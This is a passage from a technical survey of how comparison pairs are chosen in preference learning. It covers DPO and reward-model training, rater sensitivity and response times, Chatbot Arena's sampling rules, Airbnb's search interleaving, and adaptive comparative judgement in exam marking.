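The best-supported explanation is that estimating scores and training a policy need different pairs. In the experiments of Melikidze and colleagues, pairs of responses from large and small Qwen models gave the highest gain after DPO and the lowest for reward models. Infomax tied for the lowest gain after DPO but slightly beat random pairs for reward models. The responses came from the same pool and both kinds of training started from the same model, so the purpose of the training must account for much of the difference.

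The Qwen pairs also required no labels, because the method assumes that the model with 32 billion parameters writes a better response than the one with 0.6 billion. The policy can therefore learn a lot from a pair even when a rater's answer would add almost no information.

This follows from the log-loss, which gives each pair a weight of 1 − σ(d). In DPO, d is the pair's current gap in implicit reward. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the starting policy, so d is zero and every pair has a weight of ½, even if it is completely saturated for the reward model. A pair's weight falls only as the policy learns to favour the better response.

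This also weakens Qi and colleagues' theoretical case for small gaps. They argue that pairs with small gaps have a stronger effect on training, but they calculate the gaps with an already trained model rather than the one they are about to train. Their results are still a problem for the explanation, because small gaps helped them train both policies and reward models.

### Wrong labels on close pairs

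The paper on image generators attributes its results to noise, because raters may not reliably detect a small gap. Simulations by Jayasinghe and colleagues fit this explanation, since choosing uncertain pairs was no longer the best strategy for ranking when noise was high. But the labels in the image experiment came from the same reward model that measured the gaps, so even the close pairs had labels that matched their scores, and those pairs still gave the worst results.

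A simple calculation also suggests that wrong labels are not the main problem. The next table shows how much better the preferred response is than the rejected one, on average, both when the labels are always right and when they follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Gap | Average advantage with perfect labels | Average advantage with Bradley–Terry labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
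| 4 | 4 | 3.9 |

Label errors remove most of the advantage at a gap of 0.2, but even with perfect labels, the advantage would be far smaller than at a gap of 2. Close pairs would therefore be less useful than widely separated pairs for training a policy even without noise, and noise can make them less useful still.

Oh and colleagues varied label quality by using three versions of GPT-5 as the rater. Choosing pairs at random remained competitive under all three, so better labels didn't make it worthwhile to look for pairs with large gaps. None of these experiments tested the explanation directly by having several people label the same close pairs and then retraining the model on the corrected labels.

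### Unreliable predictions and different pools

A rule based on predicted gaps can work only if the predictions are reasonably accurate. Melikidze and colleagues built their ensemble on the features of a strong existing reward model, and its predictions were clearly good enough. With only two ratings per prompt, DRTS found pairs whose average gap was 84% of the gap found when the judge rated all 30 responses, and DeltaUCB reached 78%.

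APL estimates gaps from the policy's implicit rewards, so every estimate is zero for the first batch and the learner has no basis for choosing between pairs. This could help explain why APL did no better than random choice, although Oh and colleagues don't test how accurate its estimates are.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos suspected that unreliable early ratings would also cause a Swiss tournament to pair items badly, so they tried using random pairs for the first half of the comparisons. When the total number of comparisons was small, this did worse than using a Swiss tournament throughout. Early errors can matter, but starting with random pairs is not necessarily a good way to deal with them.

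The pools also differ in how much quality varies. Melikidze and colleagues combined models whose sizes differ by a factor of more than 1,000, so a learner that looks for large gaps in quality can find very good and very bad responses to the same prompt. Oh and colleagues took all their candidates from a single model, so even the largest gap may have been modest. A narrow pool could explain why the pairs they chose did not beat random ones, but so could poor predictions.

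The set of prompts seems to matter less. Melikidze and colleagues repeated their experiment with three other sets, the largest with 272,000 prompts, and their rules again gave larger gains after DPO than random pairs did. But they used the same 30 models each time, so they didn't test a narrower range of quality. Someone would have to run DRTS or DeltaUCB on responses from a single model, with the same reward ensemble and judge, to separate the effect of the pool from that of the predictions.

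## Studies of human judges: noise, attention and response time

The formulas for choosing questions depend on the labeller's sensitivity, which is the same on every question for a reward model but may vary for people. The cleanest test comes from perception, where an experimenter can set the true gap. In a 2017 experiment, Tavares, Perona and Rangel showed 25 people two tilted bars and asked which was closer to a target angle. One bar was zero to three steps closer than the other. Xing analysed the 31,854 answers and found that, when pooled, they followed the sigmoid curve, with the log odds of choosing the better bar rising by 1.14 per step. On that curve, the better bar wins 76% of the time when it is one step closer and 97% when it is three steps closer.

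But the participants differed greatly. The log odds of a correct answer rose by 0.45 per step for the least sensitive person and by 2.70 for the most sensitive, which corresponds to 61% and 94% correct answers at a one-step difference. The sigmoid link fits these data well, but β must vary between participants. Comparing two angles is also much simpler than comparing two chatbot answers. Experimenters can't set the true quality gap between two answers, and a rater may overlook the difference that matters.

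### Questions people can answer

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, tested whether the rule used to choose questions affects how easy people find them to answer. They start with the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast its user wants it to move, and considers all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Under volume removal, the older rule, the robot looks for a question that splits the possibilities in half. It might ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, two speeds that few people could tell apart.

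Asking about 2.5 and 7.5 metres per second also splits the possibilities in half. Suppose the score falls by one point for each metre per second away from the user's ideal. The previous question then has an expected information gain of 0.007 bits and this one has 0.74 bits, but volume removal rates them equally. Bıyık and colleagues explain that volume removal works in practice only because the search usually stops at a more useful question before reaching the one it rates highest, which shows the same option twice.

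The user study had 15 participants for two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, and 12 for a real robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions, 15 chosen by each rule, in random order. After each question, they rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale, and the information-gain questions were rated easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Participants also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart when answering those questions, a significant difference in both simulated tasks (p < 0.05 for driving and p < 0.005 for tossing).

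At the end of the simulated tasks, participants compared the behaviours the robot had learned under each rule and preferred the one learned with information gain (p < 0.05). The paper plots the average ratings but doesn't give the numbers, so the size of these effects is hard to judge. Participants had ranked the relevant features beforehand to help them answer consistently, which paid raters seldom do.

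The study compares information gain only with volume removal. In the paper's simulations, random questions led to only slightly more wrong answers than information gain did. Volume removal is therefore unusually bad at producing answerable questions, and switching from random questions to information gain probably won't make the work much easier for raters.

Information gain also relies on the model to predict which questions are easy. The model predicts an easy choice when the score gap is large, which is wrong if the rater doesn't notice the difference. Bıyık and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for questions that are hard to interpret. Their example penalty favours pairs that differ mainly in one feature, but they tested it only on simulated users.

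### Close pairs and hidden differences

Xing's model allows sensitivity to vary from question to question. The log odds that a rater picks the first option are

η + βd

where d is the score gap the rater would see after considering everything relevant. The multiplier β is low when the important difference is hard to notice. The term η is a pull towards one option for other reasons, such as its position or a familiar format. The idea comes from the theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort of gathering information. In that theory, β is one divided by the cost of information.

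A rater comparing two computer programs may find the choice hard because the scores are close, as when both work and one is slightly tidier, or because the difference is hidden, as when one has a security flaw that takes an hour to find. The next table compares these two cases with one where the gap is large and easy to see, with η set to zero in all three.

| Case | Gap d | β | First option wins | Answers to measure d with a standard error of 0.2 | Minimum answers to find the better option (5% error) |
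|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.2 | 1 | 55% | 101 | 82 |
| Hidden | 2 | 0.1 | 55% | 10,100 | 82 |
| Large and visible | 2 | 1 | 88% | 238 | 2 |

The choices look the same in the first two cases, and a learner that assumes β = 1 will conclude that the gap is 0.2 in both. Near an even split, the information about d is proportional to β², so an answer about the hidden difference gives a hundredth as much. The last column uses Xing's lower bound. To keep the probability of picking the wrong option at or below α, any procedure needs at least

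n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)²/(βd tanh(βd/2))

answers. When βd is small, halving β quadruples this number, and if β is zero no number of answers is enough.

This matters for every rule that looks for evenly split answers. A learner that assumes constant sensitivity will overestimate the value of asking about hidden differences. After enough answers, its reward heads will all estimate a small gap, and it will stop selecting a pair that may be very important. Xing proves that the total information in the answers similarly limits what a learner can find out when it chooses each question based on earlier answers. To learn about a hidden difference, a project has to make it more visible, such as by giving raters more time or a tool that checks the code.

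### Why choices alone can't separate the explanations

For each pair, the choices determine only the log odds, while the model has three unknowns (the gap in scores, β and η). If the first option wins 60% of the time, the log odds are 0.41. With β = 1, the gap could be 0.41 if η is 0, or −1 if η is 1.41. Xing proves that for any scores and any values of β, some values of η reproduce all the choice probabilities exactly. Without η, if each pair can have its own β, any scores that rank each pair in the same order as the majority still fit.

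More answers don't help, because they only measure the same log odds more precisely. Restricting the model does help. For example, if β is the same for every pair and η is zero, the scores are determined up to a choice of unit and origin. The result therefore rules out learning the scores from choices with no assumptions about attention, but some reasonable assumptions may still make it possible.

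Differences in attention can also reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, options A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raters easily notice the difference between B and C but have trouble seeing how A differs from either.

| Pair | True gap | β | Observed wins for the better option | Wins predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
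| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The better option wins a majority in every pair. Yet if the learner asks about all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A, with scores of 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. This happens because B's clear wins over C outweigh its losses to A.

This result depends on how often the learner asks about each pair. If it asked about A and B one and a half times as often as about each of the other pairs, the fitted scores would put A first. When the main goal is to find the best option, the learner can therefore guard against this error by comparing the leading candidates directly, instead of relying on how each does against weaker ones.

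The theory motivates the formula η + βd without fully deriving it, and nobody has measured how β varies across pairs of chatbot answers. The tilted-bar data show that sensitivity differs between people, which doesn't tell us how it varies between pairs. Xing also finds cycles in public chatbot votes that no single set of scores can reproduce, but pooling different voters and prompts could also cause them. Toner and colleagues' travel survey, where people answered less consistently when the options differed more, is still some of the best human evidence that sensitivity can depend on the question.

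### Raters who differ in reliability

A noisier rater can reveal more about the size of a large gap between two options, because the rater sometimes picks the worse one, and how often that happens depends on the size of the gap. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, use this to choose which rater to ask. The learner calculates how accurate its estimates would be, on average, after one more answer from each available rater, then asks the rater with the highest expected accuracy.

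The experiment tested the rule on 21 raters with sensitivities between 0 and 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether the food was vegan-friendly. The learner saw 100 random pairs, and the experiment was repeated with 100 sets of true weights. The rule did better than always asking the most consistent rater, picking raters at random, or always using β = 1. It began with consistent raters, whose answers quickly show which option is better, and then moved to noisier ones to learn how much better.

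All the raters were simulated, and the learner knew their sensitivities. The restaurants' scores typically differed by about 30 points, so even a rater with β = 0.2 would pick the worse restaurant only about once in 400 comparisons. Such large gaps make consistent raters much less useful than they would be with closer options.

The tilted-bar data suggest that people differ enough for the choice of rater to matter. Under the formula β²σ'(βd), the most sensitive participant gives about nine times as much information as the least sensitive about a gap of one step. For a gap of three steps, the least sensitive gives about 15 times as much as the most sensitive. This calculation assumes that the learner knows each person's β, which it would have to estimate from earlier answers, and that errors come from random noise. Errors are less useful to the learner when they arise because a rater is careless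 on some questions or wants something different.

Ignoring the differences between raters distorts the estimates. If half the raters had the lowest sensitivity in that experiment and half the highest, their pooled answers would make a three-step gap look only 1.8 times as large as a one-step gap. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) extend the choice of rater to differences in expertise and price, and let the learner decide when to stop asking and act on what it has learned. They describe their applications as a proof of concept.

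### How response time adds information

People usually decide faster when one option is much better. The standard explanation in psychology is the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until there is enough to decide.

1. The rater starts with zero evidence in favour of either option.
2. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the gap d, with random noise on top.
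3. When it reaches an upper barrier the rater picks the first option, and when it reaches a lower barrier the second.
4. The time this takes is the decision time. Recorded response time also includes the time needed to read the options and press a button.

If the barriers are at +½ and −½, the probability of choosing the first option is exactly σ(d), so the model agrees with Bradley–Terry when the learner ignores the times. The average decision time is

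tanh(d/2)/(2d)

and its limit is ¼ when d is zero. (The unit of time is arbitrary.) A more cautious rater has barriers further apart, and so takes longer and answers more consistently.

To calculate how much the time adds, let E be the evidence at the decision, which is +½ or −½, and T the decision time. The log probability of observing E and T depends on d only through dE − d²T/2, so its derivative with respect to d is E − dT. The variance of this derivative is the Fisher information, which equals the average decision time under the model. We use this in the next table to compare choices alone with choices and times together.

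| Gap d | Average decision time, relative to an even match | Answers for a standard error of 0.2, choices only | Answers for a standard error of 0.2, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 92% | 127 | 108 |
| 2 | 76% | 238 | 131 |
| 4 | 48% | 1,415 | 207 |
| 6 | 33% | 10,136 | 301 |
| 10 | 20% | 550,712 | 500 |

Decision times add no information when the options are evenly matched, but a great deal when the gap between them is large. With them, the required number of answers grows roughly in proportion to the gap instead of exponentially. Decision times also change which questions are best. For car parks that differ only in walking time, the information about the weight w becomes z tanh(wz/2)/(2w), which keeps rising with the difference z. In theory, a wider gap is therefore always better, and the optimum at 2.4 disappears. In practice, the time taken to make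 a very quick decision is hard to separate from the time it takes to read and click.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) built this into a bandit algorithm. For each pair, the learner codes the choices as +1 or −1 and divides the average choice by the average decision time. Under the model, this ratio is proportional to the gap. If a rater picks the first option all ten times in each of two pairs, taking an average of 2 seconds for one pair and half a second for the other, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Choices alone would give no finite estimate of the gap for either pair. The learner then fits a linear regression to the ratios from all the pairs.

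They used three data sets of real food choices. In the first, 42 people chose between gambles over two foods. In the second, 31 people compared each of 17 snacks with a fixed reference snack ten times. In the third, 39 people chose between pairs of snacks. The team fitted the diffusion model to each person, then used the fitted model to simulate new choices and response times for the bandit algorithm. They ran each version 300 times per person and limited the total response time instead of the number of questions, because close pairs take longer.

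On all three data sets, using response times along with choices gave a lower error rate in finding the best option than using choices alone. It also beat a choice-only method that concentrated on close pairs. The paper plots the error rates but doesn't give the reductions as numbers. The feedback was simulated with the diffusion model, so these experiments show how useful response times would be if people followed that model exactly, with realistic parameters.

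### Later work and tests on people

Li, Zhang and colleagues' method needs several answers to the same pair, but chatbot raters usually see each pair once. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, avoid this problem by predicting the average decision time from the features of the pair. An error in that prediction would normally distort the scores, so they add a correction term to the loss that cancels the error to first order. They prove that the variance of the estimated weights grows linearly with the size of the true weights, rather than exponentially as it does when the learner uses only choices. On Pick-a-Pic, a collection of AI-generated images, their method had a lower error than the usual log-loss. The choices and times in this test were simulated with the diffusion model of decision-making, using scores from a reward model.

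Two papers from May 2026 apply the diffusion model to raters with different preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives each rater a separate drift. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* studies a model that must adapt to a new rater from a few examples. It proves that choices alone are not always enough for this adaptation, and that adding response times removes this obstacle when raters follow the diffusion model.

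In the tilted-bar experiment, the average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest difference. This is about what the diffusion model predicts if participants spent roughly 0.4 seconds seeing the bars and responding. But individual times vary a lot. Xing estimates that one response time gives 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. One choice gives 0.33 bits about which bar is better and by how much, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference alone, because either bar was equally likely to be the better one.

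Xing suggests that response times could help separate close pairs from hidden differences. The experiment doesn't test this, because participants could see everything relevant. Under the diffusion model, if a rater doesn't notice a security flaw, the evidence won't drift towards the safer program, and the decision will take as long as it would for a tie. A rater who guesses quickly could make the gap between the programs look large.

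Evidence from people rating language-model outputs is less encouraging. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested response times on MultiPref, a data set with 227 crowdworkers and 5,323 prompts. They compared times only within the same worker, because workers differ in speed, and trained a reward model to predict larger reward gaps for faster answers. With simulated response times, the method needed only 61% to 83% as much data as the usual log-loss to reach the same performance, but it did poorly with MultiPref's real times.

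Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the task was the problem, because workers also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several categories and write justifications. Long answers would cause difficulty even without these extra tasks, because a one-second difference in decision time is almost impossible to detect when reading takes a minute, give or take 15 seconds.

Shorter, more structured choices may suit the method better. In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 30 people choose between mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each criterion. The model treats a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference and a long look at a criterion as a sign of its importance. They report that adding this information brought the model closer to people's actual preferences.

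### Graded answers

The learner can also ask about the size of the gap directly. Bıyık and colleagues let users answer "about equal". If d is the first option's score minus the second's, their model has users choose the first with probability σ(d − δ), the second with probability σ(−d − δ), and "about equal" otherwise. With δ = 1, the probability of "about equal" is 46% when the scores are the same, 22% at a gap of 2 and 4% at a gap of 4.

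The "about equal" option is most useful for larger gaps. To reach a standard error of 0.2, the learner needs 87 answers instead of 100 at a gap of zero, 125 instead of 238 at a gap of 2, and 553 instead of 1,415 at a gap of 4. The option replaces some of the near-certain wins with an answer that is still somewhat unpredictable. With simulated users, it reduced wrong answers and sped up learning in all four tasks. Discarding the "about equal" answers slowed learning noticeably in three of them.

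These figures assume that people use the scale consistently. Kaufmann and colleagues tested graded answers from real raters, who had marked each preference in MultiPref as "slight" or "clear". Training the reward model to predict larger gaps for clear preferences raised its score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414, 30 training runs). They suggest that the gain was small because people are unreliable at reporting the strength of their preferences, and because the method can learn only from groups of answers that include both labels.

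Agreement between raters worked better. On MultiPref, which has four judgements of each pair, treating pairs with more agreement as having larger gaps raised the score by 3.0 points. A reward model trained this way also matched the ordinary method's final score with about 30% fewer pairs.

### What the extra signals cost

The gain from agreement requires four judgements per pair. A project starting from scratch could spend the same money on one judgement of each of four pairs, and the experiment doesn't show which would be better. Agreement also measures only the product βd, so if all four people miss a flaw, the two programs will still look about equal.

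For the tilted bars, knowing whether two independent answers to the same question agree gives about 0.1 bits about the size of the difference, three times as much as one response time. This assumes that answers follow the pooled curve and that the seven possible differences, from three steps in favour of one bar to three in favour of the other, are equally common. Repeating the question requires a second judgement, while the software can record the response time without extra work from the judge.

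Response times are worth recording whenever raters make short, uninterrupted choices, though a project should check that they improve predictions before relying on them. Adding a "slightly better" or "about equal" button takes little extra effort, but the evidence from chatbot raters gives no reason to expect a large gain. Eye tracking needs special equipment and is harder to interpret. In the tilted-bar data, looking at one bar for an extra second was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as a one-step advantage in accuracy. Looking longer may make people more likely to choose a bar, but they may also look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it.

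## Comparisons in deployed systems: search engines, chatbot rankings and exam marking

Search companies, operators of chatbot rankings and exam assessors have collected comparisons for years, from far more people than laboratory studies have. They choose which pairs to compare for both practical and statistical reasons.

### Interleaving search results

In interleaving, a search engine mixes the results of two ranking methods in one list and records which method's results people choose. Yue and Joachims had this test in mind when they named the dueling bandit problem, and each merged list is one round of that problem. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Airbnb uses to test changes to its ranking of places to stay.

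1. A coin toss decides which method goes first.
2. The software takes each method's highest-ranked listing that isn't yet in the merged list.
3. If these are two different listings, they form a competitive pair and enter the list in the order set by the coin toss. If they are the same listing, it enters the list but counts for neither method.
4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 until the list is full.

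Suppose the current method ranks five listings a, b, c, d, e and the new one ranks b, c, a, f, g. If the current method goes first, the merged list is a, b, c, d, f. A booking of a or d counts for the current method, b or f for the new one, and c for neither. Airbnb works out which method won more often for each user, then tests whether significantly more users favoured one method than the other.

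The coin toss gives both methods an equal chance of getting the higher position in every pair, so someone who clicks at random favours neither. An older version, balanced interleaving, could favour one method when the two lists were nearly identical.

### Fifty times less traffic

The usual alternative is an A/B test, which shows each method to a separate group of users and compares how often the groups book. Much of the difference between two groups comes from who happens to be planning a trip. Interleaving removes most of this noise because every user chooses from both methods' results. Zhang and colleagues trace interleaving's reputation for sensitivity to experiments at Microsoft and Yahoo that Chapelle and colleagues reported in 2012.

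At Airbnb, interleaving needed about a fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test with similar statistical power. In one trial, the new method moved a random listing to the top. The A/B test took weeks to reach a conclusion, while interleaving detected the loss in bookings from one day's data on a fraction of the traffic. A team at Amazon had earlier reported a sixtyfold improvement, based on ten tests.

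This speed is useful only if the two kinds of test agree. Airbnb had tested 29 changes both ways with little or no modification in between. The results pointed in the same direction 82% of the time and had a correlation of 0.6, so the interleaving results accounted for about 36% of the variation in the A/B results. Some of the disagreement must come from noise in the A/B tests. Airbnb also uses interleaving to decide which changes to A/B test, so we can't tell from these 29 how often interleaving rejects a change that would have succeeded.

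At least one disagreement between interleaving and A/B testing was not caused by noise. A new method reordered some listings to serve a second goal and was meant to leave bookings unchanged, which it did in the A/B test. In the merged list, users saw its listings beside the current method's more attractive ones and booked those instead, so interleaving showed a large loss for the new method. Interleaving measured which listings people prefer when they can choose from both methods, while the A/B test measured what they do when they see only one method's list.

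Airbnb also uses a method that doesn't merge the two rankings. It calculates both for every search, shows the user only one, and checks where the booked listing stood in each. The method's main measure needed about a fifteenth of the traffic of an A/B test, and its correlation with A/B results was 0.65 over 30 experiments.

In each of these experiments, Airbnb tested one new method against the current one, so the records show how informative a duel between two rankings can be, but not how much a bandit algorithm would save by choosing the duels.

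### How Chatbot Arena chooses pairs

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a public website that ranks language models by visitors' votes. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site chooses the models and reveals their names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024. The site fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes and publishes the resulting scores.

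Chiang and colleagues also published a rule for choosing pairs. The probability of showing a pair is proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval for its win rate:

√(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes on the pair so far and V is an estimated variance. A pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to appear as a pair with 400 votes and the same V.

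When the site fits the scores, it divides each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair. Without this correction, the scores would depend on how often the site showed each pair, because real votes don't follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

To measure the savings, the team fitted scores to 213,576 real votes and simulated new votes from them.

| Goal | Votes needed with random pairs | Votes needed with the adaptive rule | Saving |
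|---|---|---|---|
| Win rates to a precision of 0.2 | 6,800 | 4,400 | 35% |
| Scores to a precision of 0.3 | 17,200 | 16,400 | 5% |

The rule helps much less with the scores used in the public ranking. It was designed for win rates, which are separate for each pair, whereas a model's score draws on all the votes that involve it. There is also little to gain from avoiding uneven matches, because votes on them remain informative. Visitors preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13B 81% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.5. A vote on that pair still gives about 60% as much information about the score gap as a vote on an even match.

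The gap depends on how carefully people read. Two graduate students who checked facts in a sample of these battles, spending three to five minutes on each, preferred GPT-4-Turbo 89% and 87% of the time, which implies a gap of about 2. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference between visitors and these experts to visitors making mistakes and overlooking factual errors.

A test on real votes found no benefit from adaptive sampling, but it was too weak to rule one out. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) used 3,325 Arena votes on five models to learn which model suits which kind of prompt. After 300 rounds, adaptive and uniform sampling did about equally well, and neither was much better than guessing.

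### How Arena samples models now

Arena's later policies take more account of what visitors want. In a post for the site's second anniversary, LMArena said it showed the best and newest models more often because visitors asked for them and to collect votes on new models quickly. One version of its policy gave the ten highest-ranked models a sampling weight of 3.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticized the site for uneven sampling. According to a summary by the programmer Simon Willison, a few companies, most notably Google and OpenAI, had their models selected for far more contests than others.

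Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, public models typically have equal chances of selection, with adjustments for the integrity of the ranking and visitors' experience. The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, listed sampling new and leading models more often as an example. Every battle includes at least one public model. At least 20% of battles are between two public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased model that a company is testing. A public model needs at least 1,000 votes before it enters the ranking.

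Arena still reweights the votes and states that this keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities are. Reweighting can correct for how often the site shows each pair, but not for who votes or what they ask. It also makes the scores noisier if votes on rarely shown pairs get very large weights. Nobody outside the company can measure whether the current policy needs more or fewer votes than an alternative, because the site hasn't published a live trial comparing sampling rules.

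### Cycles in Arena votes

If model A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that A beats C 69% of the time. If the actual figure is different, no set of scores can reproduce all three rates. The part that scores can't reproduce is called cyclic, even if A still beats C most of the time.

Xing measured the cyclic part of the votes in a public set of 57,477 Arena battles. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 of the 496 possible pairs among 32 models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds. Sampling noise alone would produce some cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting scores. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of them (p = 0.008).

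The cycles are statistically clear but small. Giving each model a single score loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after correcting for noise. At the corrected rate, even someone who knew both the true win rates and those implied by the best single scores would need about 3,300 votes to find the true rates 20 times as likely. The evidence for cycles is also weaker when each tie counts as half a win for both models (p = 0.06).

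Xing's theory of limited attention predicts cycles, but pooling prompts and voters can also produce them. Suppose prompts are split equally among coding, where the models rank A, B, C from best to worst; writing, where they rank B, C, A; and mathematics, where they rank C, A, B. If voters always choose the better model, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. Within each subject, a single set of scores describes the votes perfectly, but the pooled votes form a cycle. The largest excess of cycles in Xing's data was on coding prompts, where judging takes the most effort, but there were too few votes for a firm conclusion (p = 0.088).

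### Votes between related models

In a much larger analysis, *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models and found a different departure from the Bradley–Terry model. Voters were more sensitive to differences between related models than between unrelated ones. Their estimated sensitivity was 1.37 times as high for two versions of the same model, 1.26 times for two sizes of one generation, and 1.12 times for other pairs from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

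Bakshi and colleagues suggest that related models share most of their quirks, so these cancel out and the vote depends on the few details that differ. Pairs with more similar wording did show the effect more strongly. Bakshi and colleagues see this as evidence against Xing's explanation, because they expect limited attention to make similar answers harder to tell apart and bring the votes closer to even. However, similar wording could make the remaining difference easier to spot, and Xing's formula allows for that.

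A company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one learns more from direct votes between them than the standard model implies. When the gap is small, information grows with the square of sensitivity, so a decisive vote between two versions of a model gives about 1.9 times as much information as one between unrelated models. Two versions tie more often (in 44% of votes, against 35% for unrelated models), which lowers the advantage to about 1.6 times per vote.

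Correcting for family relationships between chatbots improved the predicted odds between related ones but barely changed the order of the public ranking. Statistical models that allow for cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, predicted new votes almost no better than plain scores did.

### Adaptive comparative judgement

Exam marking is harder, because a student's grade may depend on a few dozen comparisons. In comparative judgement, judges compare whole pieces of work in pairs instead of giving marks. A strict judge and a lenient one can agree on which piece is better, so their standards cancel out. Software then fits scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which education researchers usually call the Rasch model.

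The adaptive version chooses pairs of similar estimated quality. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes how a team at Goldsmiths, University of London, used it to assess 357 design portfolios, each representing seven hours' work. The first four rounds used the Swiss system from chess. After that, the software looked for pairs with a score gap of 0.67, where the better portfolio wins about two times in three and a judgement still gives 90% of the maximum information about the gap.

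The 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons, which is about 19 per portfolio and 5% of all possible pairs. The developers reported a reliability of 0.95, very high for a school exam. This statistic estimates how much of the variation in the scores is genuine:

reliability = 1 − (average squared standard error)/(variance of the estimated scores)

The scores had a standard deviation about 4.45 times their typical standard error, and 1 − 1/4.45² is 0.95.

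### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (2015), Bramley and Wheadon showed by simulation that this statistic can exceed 0.8 even when the judgements are random. The true figure is then zero, because the scores reflect only luck.

An average script may win its first four comparisons by luck. If its later opponents were chosen at random, it would win about half of those comparisons and its score would fall back towards the average. Adaptive pairing instead matches it with other scripts that had lucky starts. It still wins about half the time, but because its opponents also have high scores, its own high score looks justified. Unlucky scripts are matched with one another in the same way, so the estimated scores stay too far apart and the formula counts the extra spread as genuine variation.

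The measure of success is more at fault than the scores. Bakshi and colleagues note that choosing pairs based on past votes leaves the likelihood valid, so maximum likelihood estimates should still approach the right values as answers accumulate. But 19 comparisons per script may be too few. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma recommend 41 in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, and note that reliability can also look too high when judges disagree about what makes work good.

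In an experiment with real GCSE English essays, adaptive pairing substantially inflated the reported reliability, which was 0.97. Judges then compared every pair in a subset of the essays, which let the researchers measure how far the scale had stretched and lower the figure to 0.84. A separate non-adaptive study gave a reliability of 0.72, but its scores agreed slightly better with outside measures of the students' ability.

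Another check is to have a second team of judges assess the same work. If both teams value the same qualities, the correlation between their scores should be close to the reliability. Kimbell reports two mathematics studies with correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 and reliabilities of about 0.9. For International Baccalaureate essays, the reliability was 0.95 but the correlation was 0.64. An inflated reliability could explain the gap, but so could a difference in what the teams valued.

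The same danger arises whenever a learner uses its current estimates to select pairs and then measures its progress on those same pairs. A project that trains a reward model on comparisons chosen this way should test it on new comparisons selected without using the model. Zhao and Jun's algorithm includes a similar precaution in its final fit.

### The developers' reply

The developers of the adaptive software accepted the criticism. Kimbell describes a 2018 study in which two of them, Rangel-Smith and Lynch, simulated the judging of 100 scripts over 40 rounds. The reliability figure was most inflated in the first ten rounds and when judges were inconsistent. They recommended a wider gap between the paired scripts and a minimum number of rounds before anyone relies on the figure.

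| Score gap | Better script wins | Information about the gap, relative to an even match | Minimum rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (original rule) | 66% | 90% | none set |
| 1.5 | 82% | 60% | 15 |
| 2.5 | 92% | 28% | 12 |

In discussions with Kimbell in 2020, Bramley agreed that a gap of 1.5 was sensible and that 15 rounds would then remove the inflation. The education company RM has since built the changes into its software.

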